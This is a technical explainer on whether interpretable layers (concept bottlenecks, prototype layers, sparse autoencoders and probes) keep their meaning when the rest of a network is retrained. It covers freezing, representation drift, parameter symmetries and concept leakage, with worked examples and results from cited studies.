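# Do interpretable layers keep their meaning when the rest of the network is retrained?

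## What it means to hold an interpretable layer fixed

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on the results, called activations. For most layers, nobody can say what a given activation stands for. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.

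Some networks have an interpretable component, a part whose values come with names or example images, so that a person can read, say, a high score for "bone spur" on an X-ray. People check these labels on one set of weights, but the network usually changes afterwards because developers adapt it to new data or tasks. An obvious precaution is pinning, which means holding the component fixed while the rest of the network trains, but this doesn't settle whether the labels are still true afterwards.

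An upstream part $g$ of the network turns the input $x$ into activations $h = g(x)$ at the interpretable layer. A downstream part $f$ turns $h$ into the output, so the whole network computes $f(g(x))$. A readout translates $h$ into the labels a person sees. It may be a simple rule, such as "the first coordinate means striped", or a fitted classifier. Some networks also have a side channel, a path from input to output that skips the named concepts.

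Since $h$ is only a list of numbers, the label "striped" is a claim about which images produce which numbers, and $g$ determines that. If $g$ changes, the claim needs checking again, even if the readout stays the same.

### Four kinds of interpretable component

A concept layer holds scores for concepts that people chose in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that first predict the concepts and then predict the answer from the concepts alone. The part before the concept layer is the concept encoder, and the part after it is the label predictor. For knee X-rays, they used ten clinical variables, such as joint space narrowing, to predict an arthritis grade. For bird photographs, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to predict one of 200 species. In an intervention, a user overwrites a concept score by hand and sees how the answer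 changes. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3.

The readable items in a prototype layer are examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet, an image classifier that stores a set of points, called prototypes, in the network's internal space. The upstream part of the network turns an image into a grid of vectors, one per patch. Each prototype unit finds the patch vector closest to its prototype, at distance $d$, and outputs the similarity $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each class. Training moves each prototype onto the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, so people can look at that patch and read the classification as "this head looks like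 that sparrow's head".

Large language models come with no such layer. One explanation for their opacity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that rewrites the network's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes the entries $z$ from the activations $h$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

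$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and $z$ has many more entries than $h$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, and the right-hand term is the sparsity loss, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so. Newer versions differ in detail. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the Qwen3 language models with a function that zeroes every entry below a learned threshold, and penalised the number of active entries instead of their total size. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs, calls the learned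 directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the language model is hypothesised to have. A person or another model names a latent only after training, by looking at the text that activates it. Cunningham and colleagues examined one latent that responds to apostrophes, and found that removing it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s".

A probe is even simpler. It is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$ and checks the sign. Training the probe does not change the network's weights.

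In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a design intrinsic when the readable part lies on the computation path, so that changing it changes the output. Concept layers and prototype layers qualify. Probes and SAEs normally lie outside this path and receive a copy of the activations. Freezing a probe therefore does not constrain the network unless the training loss also includes the probe's output.

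### Pinning and retraining

The most direct way to hold a layer fixed is to freeze its weights, so that training does not update them. Chen and colleagues do this to ProtoPNet's final layer while the earlier layers learn. They set the weight between a prototype and its own class to 1, and the weight to every other class to −0.5. A frozen layer keeps computing the same function of its inputs, but the inputs themselves can change. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, calls a frozen part "exposed" if any path leads into it from weights that are still training. Aguilar froze 70% of an image classifier's units, cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones, and trained the classifier to recognise digits. It kept 57% accuracy on its old classes. When those connections were left in place, using the same rule to choose which units to freeze worked worse than choosing them at random.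 In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, all the layers read from and write to one shared running representation, so a frozen part normally remains exposed.

A looser approach is to penalize change by adding a term to the loss that grows as the network moves away from its old state. The term can apply to the weights, as $\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2$, or to the activations, as $\lambda\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|^2$, where the subscript 0 marks the version before retraining. The activation penalty acts on what people read, but only for the inputs on which the developer computes it.

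Continued supervision lets weights and activations move freely and keeps the labels in the training data. Koh and colleagues' joint training scheme minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g(x),\,c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on the task and each $L_{C_j}$ is the error on one concept, with true value $c_j$. This needs concept labels for the new data, which are often what a developer lacks. It also leaves room for leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept's true label.

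Retraining comes in several forms too, and they affect a component in different ways. In joint training, everything learns together from the start, so there are no earlier readings to compare with, only the meaning the designers intended. Fine-tuning continues training a finished network on new data. Training on a sequence of tasks repeats fine-tuning, often without access to the earlier data, so small shifts can add up. In reinforcement learning, a reward scores the network's outputs, and the network's own behaviour shapes the data it trains on. The component may then start to receive inputs that nobody had when they checked its labels.

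### Four tests of survival

Saying that a component "survived" retraining can mean at least four things.

An interpretable layer can keep its meaning in four senses. The first is accuracy, which means the readings are still correct, so the bone spur score is high when there is a bone spur. Checking this requires labelled data. The second is stability, which means the same inputs give the same readings as before. Checking this requires only a record of the old readings. The third is intervention, which means setting a concept or feature by hand still changes the output in the expected way. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls a version of this "intervenability" and measures it by whether the answers improve as someone fills in more of the true concept values. The fourth is dependence, which means the output still comes through the readable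 part, and not through a side channel or other features that have taken over its function (rerouting).

In the accuracy test, a frozen readout, kept from before retraining, tests whether the old labels still fit. A readout refitted to the new activations tests only whether the information is still present anywhere in the layer, so it can score perfectly even if every old label has become false.

Accuracy does not guarantee stability, or vice versa. A score can fall from 0.95 to 0.6 and still be above the threshold, so the reading is correct even though it has changed. Readings can also stay identical on all the old images, yet they may be wrong on a kind of image introduced with the new task.

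Accurate readings do not guarantee working interventions either. When Koh and colleagues replaced the label predictor of their X-ray model with a single linear layer, concept accuracy and task accuracy stayed similar, but correcting the concepts helped less. They could not explain why, and concluded that the two accuracies together are not enough to predict how well interventions will work. Espinosa Zarlenga explains more generally that intervenability is partly a property of the label predictor, so the concept scores alone cannot establish it. He also shows that interventions can work when the readings are mediocre. He trained a bird classifier with no loss for matching the concepts, but during training he overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values and required it to output the right species. Interventions on those neurons worked, although a randomly chosen bird with an attribute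 outscored a randomly chosen bird without it only about 81% of the time, against 94% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

The gap between accuracy and dependence has the most evidence behind it, because it is the standing objection to probes. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Early work assumed that it does. It may not, because activations can hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes as "leftover" information from earlier processing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in an image model that counts objects. They copied activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy,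 yet copying those patches' activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but copying their activations flipped the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split inside a single probe. They used an SAE to break down a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into latents. Some of the latents that weigh heavily in the probe also strongly influence the model's true-or-false answers, and removing those flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing latents that matter only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The probe-only latents changed the probe's own reading more than the shared ones did. Both studies examined one fixed set of weights, so the gap between what a probe can recover and what the output depends on exists before any retraining.

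Intervention and dependence are more closely related, but with a side channel, interventions can work as expected even when the output depends little on the readable layer. Suppose a network computes $y = 2h_1 - h_2 + s(x)$, where $s(x)$ bypasses the readable layer. Raising $h_1$ by one still adds 2 to the output, as expected. But if $s(x)$ is usually much larger than the other terms, the readable layer contributes little to the network's answers.

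### Stripes and spots

Even in a network with only two readable coordinates, a label can become wrong while task performance stays perfect. In one such network, striped inputs give $h = (1,0)$ and spotted inputs give $h = (0,1)$. The output is $2h_1 - h_2$, which is 2 for stripes and −1 for spots. A frozen readout labels $h_1$ "striped".

Now suppose retraining swaps the two coordinates and swaps the output weights to match. Stripes give $(0,1)$, spots give $(1,0)$, and the output is $-h_1 + 2h_2$. Stripes still produce 2 and spots still produce −1, so the task loss is unchanged. But the fixed readout now fires on spots instead of stripes.

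If the output weights are frozen as well, the swap changes the output, but another change still leaves it the same. The striped input can stay at $(1,0)$ while the spotted input moves from $(0,1)$ to $(1,3)$. The output for spots is still $2 \cdot 1 - 3 = -1$, but the readout for spots has gone from 0 to 1, so both kinds of input now count as striped.

| | $h$ for stripes | $h$ for spots | Output rule | Outputs (stripes, spots) | Frozen readout (stripes, spots) |
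|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | $2h_1-h_2$ | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Coordinates swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | $-h_1+2h_2$ | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Output weights frozen | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | $2h_1-h_2$ | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

Both altered networks fail on accuracy and stability, but pass on dependence because the layer is the only path to the output. A refitted readout would be perfect in either network: $h_2$ after the swap, and $1 - h_2/3$ with frozen output weights. Intervention tests give mixed results. After the swap, raising the coordinate labelled "striped" by one lowers the output by 1, where it used to add 2. With the output weights frozen, the same change still adds 2, so that test would pass. But if a user notices that the spotted input is wrongly marked as striped and corrects $h_1$ from 1 to 0, the output goes from −1, which was right, to −3. Koh and colleagues saw something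 similar in an X-ray model that they had trained with very little weight on the concepts. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

The move from $(0,1)$ to $(1,3)$ is a step of $(1,2)$, and the output rule gives $2 \cdot 1 - 2 = 0$ for that step. Any multiple of the step also leaves the output unchanged, so the reading for spots could be made 5 or −40. More generally, an upstream change in a direction that has no effect downstream does not change the task loss. Freezing the readout and the output weights does not prevent this, because neither of them moved. An activation penalty would have raised the loss here, and so would continued supervision with labels for stripes.

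The number of such directions depends on the shapes of the layers. A linear label predictor that turns ten concept scores into one arthritis grade leaves at least nine dimensions along which the concept scores can change without changing the grade. By contrast, the last layer of a language model typically computes far more output scores than it has input coordinates. If its weights are frozen and have full rank, and every output score stays the same, the activations feeding it cannot change. However, a narrow fine-tuning task constrains only a few of those scores, and the guarantee does not extend to earlier layers.

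The swap is one of many weight changes that leave a network's outputs the same. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe these changes for linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ preserves every output but rotates, stretches or mixes the hidden coordinates. When they let the weights drift at random among settings that solve the task equally well, a linear decoder fitted at the start quickly lost its accuracy. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any image in the training set.

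In a nonlinear network, swapping neurons always leaves the outputs exactly unchanged, but some other choices of $Q$ do not. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for a broad class of exact symmetries in networks with one hidden layer, the activations change only through adding, duplicating or rescaling features. More spare neurons allow more of these changes. For final layers, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proved that if two models always give the same output scores, an invertible linear map connects their hidden states, provided that those states span the space and the output weights have full rank. A probe from one model must then be rewritten in the other model's coordinates to work there.

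Training does not necessarily move the hidden layer along a free direction. In the striped and spotted network, if the upstream part is a single linear layer and the output weights are frozen, plain gradient descent on the task loss never moves $h$ along $(1,2)$, because each update shifts it only along the perpendicular direction $(2,-1)$. Deeper upstream parts can move $h$ along the free direction because their coordinates share weights. Neuroscientists call the resulting change in internal activity for the same inputs representation drift, and in brains it can continue while behaviour stays stable. Braun and colleagues found that linear networks that tolerate noise in their own weights must keep a fixed pattern of similarities between inputs, determined by the training data. This limits how the hidden layer can change but still allows it to rotate, and a rotation is enough to break a frozen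 readout.

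## Concept scores that carry more than the concept

A concept score can carry unrelated information even under continued supervision, which seems the safest kind of pinning because the loss rises when a score drifts from its concept label. In a concept bottleneck model, the label predictor also receives only the concept scores. The true value of "has a bone spur" is yes or no, but the model's score for it is a continuous number. That score can fall on the correct side of the threshold and still vary in ways unrelated to bone spurs, and the label predictor can use that variation. This leakage can arise the first time a model trains, and the amount depends partly on the training scheme.

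### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. Independent training fits the concept encoder $g$ to the concept labels and the label predictor $f$ to the true concepts, so $f$ receives $g(x)$ only at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits $f$ to its predictions, so $f$ can adapt to the mistakes that $g$ tends to make. Joint training fits both parts at once, on the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept losses.

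Only joint training lets the answer's loss reshape the concept encoder. Writing $\theta_g$ for the encoder's weights and $\hat c = g(x)$ for its scores, the gradient that updates the encoder is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_g} = \left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat c} + \lambda\sum_j \frac{\partial L_{C_j}}{\partial \hat c}\right)\frac{\partial \hat c}{\partial \theta_g}$$

In independent and sequential training, the $L_Y$ term is absent. In joint training, it pushes each score in the direction that improves the answer, while the concept term pulls the score back towards its concept label. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, it approaches the sequential scheme.

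| Training | $f$ learns from | Does the answer's loss reach $g$? | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | no | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predicted concepts | no | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predicted concepts | yes | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept loss | (ordinary network) | yes | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

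On the birds, joint training closed most of the gap to an ordinary network, and its concept errors were no higher than those of the other schemes. But Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe joint training as giving higher initial accuracy but less improvement when people intervene.

### The first demonstrations

Two papers from 2021 explained where the extra accuracy could come from. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same X-ray and bird datasets as Koh and colleagues and examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, they showed that an accurate concept score can depend on parts of the image that don't show the concept. They blamed joint training and recommended training the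 concept encoder without reference to the task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then found leakage without joint training. They used images of handwritten digits with no fours or fives and equal numbers of odd and even digits. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so both were always false, and a label predictor given the true concepts could only guess whether a digit was odd or even. They trained the concept encoder first, fixed it, and then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's two scores. The predictor was right on 69% of test images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

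The encoder was not trained on the task loss, so nothing in its training encouraged it to encode evenness. The scores varied because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "four" and "not four", and some digits look more like fours than others. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, which alone predicts evenness with 86% accuracy.

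Independent and sequential training produce the same encoder, so its scores contain the same by-product in either case. The label predictor can learn to use that by-product in sequential training, but not in independent training, where it sees only true concepts. Joint training can also add information to the scores beyond this by-product, wherever doing so lowers the task loss.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested this with three independent random numbers. They defined three concepts, one for whether each number was positive, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. They then trained a joint model with only two of the concepts. Those two concepts agree half the time, which determines the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third concept and can only be guessed, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. A network trained on their true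 values reached 75%, but the joint model exceeded 90% when the concept loss had a weight of 0.1 or less. Both of its scores contained information about the missing concept, each predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5.)

Mahinpei and colleagues also trained encoders on meaningless concepts, each made by randomly splitting the space of digit images in two. A label predictor using the soft scores predicted whether a digit was even with 59% accuracy from one such concept and 92% accuracy from 100. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts matter to the task.

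### Defining leakage

The formal definitions use information theory. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty in $Y$, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The mutual information $I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A)$ is how much knowing $A$ reduces that uncertainty. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the answer.

Task leakage means that a score tells more about the answer than the true concept does:

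$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Inter-concept leakage means that the score for one concept tells more about a different concept than the true value of the first concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \qquad i \neq j$$

The indices have to differ because if $j$ were equal to $i$, the right-hand side would be $H(C_i)$, which is all the information there is about $C_i$, and no score could exceed it. Some inter-concept information is legitimate because real concepts are correlated, so only the excess counts as leakage. For example, ducks, geese and swans have both webbed feet and flat bills, which makes flat bills more common among birds with webbed feet than among other birds, so even a perfect "webbed feet" score carries some information about bills.

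A third definition considers all the concepts together. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, both use the conditional form

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat C, C)$$

which is what the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows every true concept.

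These definitions can disagree about the same model. Suppose the "webbed feet" score also encodes wing colour, which is another named concept and affects the answer. The score then shows task leakage, but the conditional form gives zero because the true concepts already include wing colour. A reader of the score would still be misled. Conversely, a score that predicts its own concept poorly can lose as much information about the answer as it gains by leaking, so the comparison for that single concept shows no leakage. The conditional form would detect the leak because it supplies the true concept on both sides of the comparison.

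### A worked example

Suppose a model scores the concept "striped" at 0.9 or 0.8 when a photograph contains stripes and at 0.2 or 0.1 when it doesn't. The task is to identify which of two cameras took the photograph. Both cameras photograph stripes equally often, so the four cases below are equally likely.

| Stripes | Camera | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | A | 0.9 | 1 |
| present | B | 0.8 | 1 |
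| absent | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| absent | B | 0.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. The AUC is also perfect because every striped photograph scores higher than every plain one. The true concept carries no information about the camera, so $I(C;Y)=0$, but the score determines the camera exactly, so $I(\hat C;Y)=1$ bit. The conditional form also gives one bit.

Joint training would favour this arrangement unless $\lambda$ were large. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a striped photograph has a concept loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ at a score of 0.9 and $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.223$ at 0.8, and the losses for plain photographs are the same by symmetry. Alternating between the two values therefore adds about 0.06 to the average concept loss, compared with always using 0.9 and 0.1, but it lets the task loss fall from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss from guessing, to almost zero.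 This lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ below about 12. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.89 instead (and 0.1 and 0.11 for plain photographs), the limit would rise to about 120, although the label predictor would need larger weights to tell the values apart. Raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty for leakage, but the model can still leak by using smaller differences between scores.

Suppose a user sees a stripe score of 0.8 for a striped photograph from camera B and sets it to 1 to confirm the concept, which was already correct. A label predictor that has learned to associate 0.9 with camera A and 0.8 with camera B will probably treat 1 as a sign of camera A, so confirming the stripes changes a correct label to a wrong one.

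The same trick can survive retraining under full supervision. If a developer retrains this model to tell day from night and keeps the stripe labels in the loss, the choice within each pair can switch from encoding the camera to encoding the time of day. Every rounded score stays correct, but the old label predictor no longer works. Checking concept accuracy would not reveal the change, though comparing the raw scores with a record of the old ones would.

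### Measuring leakage

Real scores take many values and real models have many concepts, so researchers have to estimate these quantities. Three papers from 2025 do so in different ways.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the first two definitions into scores between 0 and 1. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

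$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

For interconcept leakage, they first divide the mutual information between two variables by the geometric mean of their entropies. If $N(A,B)$ stands for the result, the score for concepts $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat C_i,\hat C_j) - N(C_i,C_j)\big)$$

They average each score over all the concepts. The second score compares two predicted concepts with two true ones, so it differs slightly from the definition above, which pairs a predicted concept with a true one. The stripes model would get the maximum CTL of 1.

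Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on models that ordinary metrics cannot tell apart. Two models of coloured 3D shapes, trained with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, task accuracy did not change for the $\lambda=0.1$ model but fell by 67 percentage points for the $\lambda=0.01$ model. The leakage scores distinguished the two models without any such intervention. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for the oracle impurity score, an older measure that trains extra networks to predict each concept from the scores for the others, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also well above zero for models that round their concepts and train the two parts independently, which should not leak at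 all.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional form with two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts alone, and the other from the true concepts and the scores. The estimate is the drop in average log loss from the first classifier to the second. They tested the method on synthetic data in which they controlled how much extra information went into the scores. The estimate generally rose and fell with the true amount, but it depended on the choice of classifier. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) were the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though the true quantity can't be negative. They did not test the method on real data.

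The third measure comes from a study of bottlenecks that get their concept labels from vision-language models instead of human annotators. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the true values and one using the predicted scores, and record how far the second outperforms the first. Their LEAK score averages these gaps over every $\ell$, counting negative gaps as zero, and scales the result to a maximum of 1. The idea is that weakly related concepts should be of little help in predicting the answer, so a classifier that does well with their predicted scores must be using other information in those scores.

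For a standard concept bottleneck model with human labels, LEAK was 0.18 on synthetic 3D shapes, 0.41 on celebrity faces and 0.10 on birds. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, two of the four models with machine-made labels had LEAK values above 0.9. On the birds, all four had values of 0.02 or less, even though one had a concept AUC of only 0.25. Low values there don't show that the concepts are good, because the true bird attributes already identify the species and leaky scores can hardly predict it better. A linear classifier can also miss leaks that a more flexible label predictor would use. In the stripes example, a single threshold on the score identifies the camera only 75% of the time.

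All three groups define their measures relative to the true concepts, so a developer needs concept labels to compute any of them. The measures are not on a common scale. Makonnen and colleagues found in a preliminary test that leakage fell as $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, rose. Parisini and colleagues found the same on several datasets, but the leakage levelled off above zero. When $\lambda$ was about 10 or higher, training sometimes failed on the task, and in some models leakage rose again. Leakage levelled off higher in models whose label predictor takes logits, which are unbounded scores, than in models that use probabilities, as one would expect if a wider range of values can carry more extra information.

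Ragkousis and Parbhoo show how much accuracy can depend on this one setting. They described handwritten digits by shape properties such as thickness, length and slant, each sorted into three bins. These properties are not enough to identify a digit, and a model restricted to yes-or-no concepts got 46% right. Joint models using the same kind of label predictor got 98% with $\lambda=0.1$, 95% with $\lambda=1$ and 56% with $\lambda=100$. Over the same range of $\lambda$, concept accuracy rose only from 83% to 91%. Most of the 98% must have come from information that the named properties do not contain.

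### Rounding, sampling and trees

The direct remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. A hard concept bottleneck model does this at test time, after training the label predictor on true yes-or-no concepts. In the stripes example, rounding removes all information about the camera from the score. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction, and their two leakage scores stay close to zero on them.

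However, rounding is not enough without independent training, because a yes-or-no value can still carry extra information in its mistakes. If an encoder marks "bone spur" as present on every severely arthritic knee that lacks one, the rounded concept predicts severity better than the true concept does. A label predictor trained on such values can learn to use this pattern.

How much hard concepts reduce performance depends on how much the concepts leave out. Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained bird classifiers with 45 of the 112 attributes. With a decision tree as label predictor, the hard model got 46.5% of species right and the sequential model with soft scores got 55.6%. With a more flexible label predictor, the figures were 56.1% for hard concepts, 65.2% for sequential training and 72.3% for joint training, while an unrestricted network got 84.4%. In predicting patient recovery from intensive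 care records, hard concepts reduced performance by less than two points.

Sampling is a compromise between rounding and using the raw scores. Shin and colleagues describe a procedure from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) that treats the scores as probabilities, draws several sets of yes-or-no concepts from those probabilities, and averages the label predictor's outputs. The label predictor receives only zeros and ones, but the model's uncertainty about a concept still affects the answer. For a single concept with score $p$, the average approaches $p\,f(1) + (1-p)\,f(0)$, which is a straight line in $p$. The stripes model needs an output that goes up and down several times as the score rises. A straight line cannot do this, though a weaker leak could still get through.

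Havasi and colleagues also tried to recover some of the lost accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues describe the Havasi model as predicting hard concepts one after another, each depending on those before it, which captures the correlations between concepts. The model also has a side channel that carries the information the named concepts miss, so that it need not be encoded in their scores. When a user corrects one concept, a sampling procedure updates the others to match. Predicting concepts one by one is slow. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also object that the side channel's contents are hard to interpret and may overlap with the named concepts.

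Their own method allows some leakage but shows where it occurs. They first fit a decision tree to the true yes-or-no concepts. Each leaf holds a group of examples that the tree cannot usefully divide further. For each leaf, they then fit a small second tree with the same minimum group size, which may also use the soft scores of the concepts on the path to that leaf. If the second tree finds a new split, the split must come from the soft scores, and the reduction in entropy there estimates the leakage in bits.

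In one leaf of the bird tree, the yes-or-no concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by whether the model's probability for "solid breast pattern" was above or below 70%. A person can at least inspect that rule and decide whether to trust it. In one group of digits, a soft split raised accuracy from 45% to 58% and leaked 0.23 bits. With scores from a joint model, accuracy on the same group reached 81%, with 0.97 bits leaked. When the encoder trains separately, confining leakage to the leaves loses most of the benefit of leakage. The combined trees got 47.4% on the birds, less than one point above the hard model. Large trees are also difficult to read as a whole.

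### Is leakage always harmful?

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. Parisini and colleagues call a bottleneck model interpretable if each output can be traced, deterministically and uniquely, to the values of meaningful concepts. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the concepts don't include spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of it in the grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the hidden estimate of spread.

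Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the situation in the example is normal. A concept set is complete if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the true concepts are known ($I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$). Real concept sets are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. A model without leakage is limited to the accuracy that the listed concepts allow. He therefore argues for keeping the leakage and controlling where it goes.

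He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar C_i$, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold:

$$\text{sufficiency: } I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$
$$\text{localization: } I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where $R$ collects all the residuals, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. Under sufficiency, the residuals contain everything relevant that the named concepts miss. Under localization, the overwritten part adds as much about the answer as the true concept would. The stripes model cannot meet these conditions. It has one number per concept, so an intervention destroys the hidden bit along with the reading. Benign leakage needs extra room, such as unnamed activations beside the scores.

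To encourage it, he adds a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which is the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. If $f$ is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The data fix $H(Y\mid C)$, so lowering the loss means raising $I(Y;R\mid C)$, which is the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that interventions are already localized. Espinosa Zarlenga has no direct method for producing localization, but suggests that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, since using the supplied concept values where they appear is simpler than encoding the same information elsewhere.

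His main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independently trained model, his baseline with minimal leakage, got 47.6% of species right. Several leaky designs were more accurate, but they barely improved or got worse as he replaced predicted concepts with true ones. These interventions had worked when he trained the same designs with all 112 attributes, so the harm came from the combination of leakage and missing concepts. Interventions worked again after he added $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$. A model with 22 named scores and 500 unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy, with a concept AUC of 93.7% against 93.9% for the baseline, and improved further with each correction. He found similar results on four other tasks, with one exception that fits the stripes example. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, joint models with a single score per concept started more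 accurate than the baseline, but their accuracy dropped at first as he corrected concepts.

These results show that leakage does not necessarily ruin interventions, but they are weaker evidence about whether a person can read the model's reasons from its concepts. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ trains the model to answer correctly after interventions. Success at interventions therefore shows that the training worked, and is no longer independent evidence of how the model reaches its answers when nobody intervenes.

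Espinosa Zarlenga counts concept embedding models among the leaky designs that respond well to interventions. These models give each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and use the concept score to mix them. An intervention selects one vector outright. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector that matched the truth carried more information about the answer than the other. This is a reason for caution, since correcting a concept can improve the answer partly because the correct vector carries this extra information, and not because the label predictor uses the concept as an expert would. Parisini and colleagues also note that these models stay about as accurate on the birds when up to 90% of the concepts are missing.

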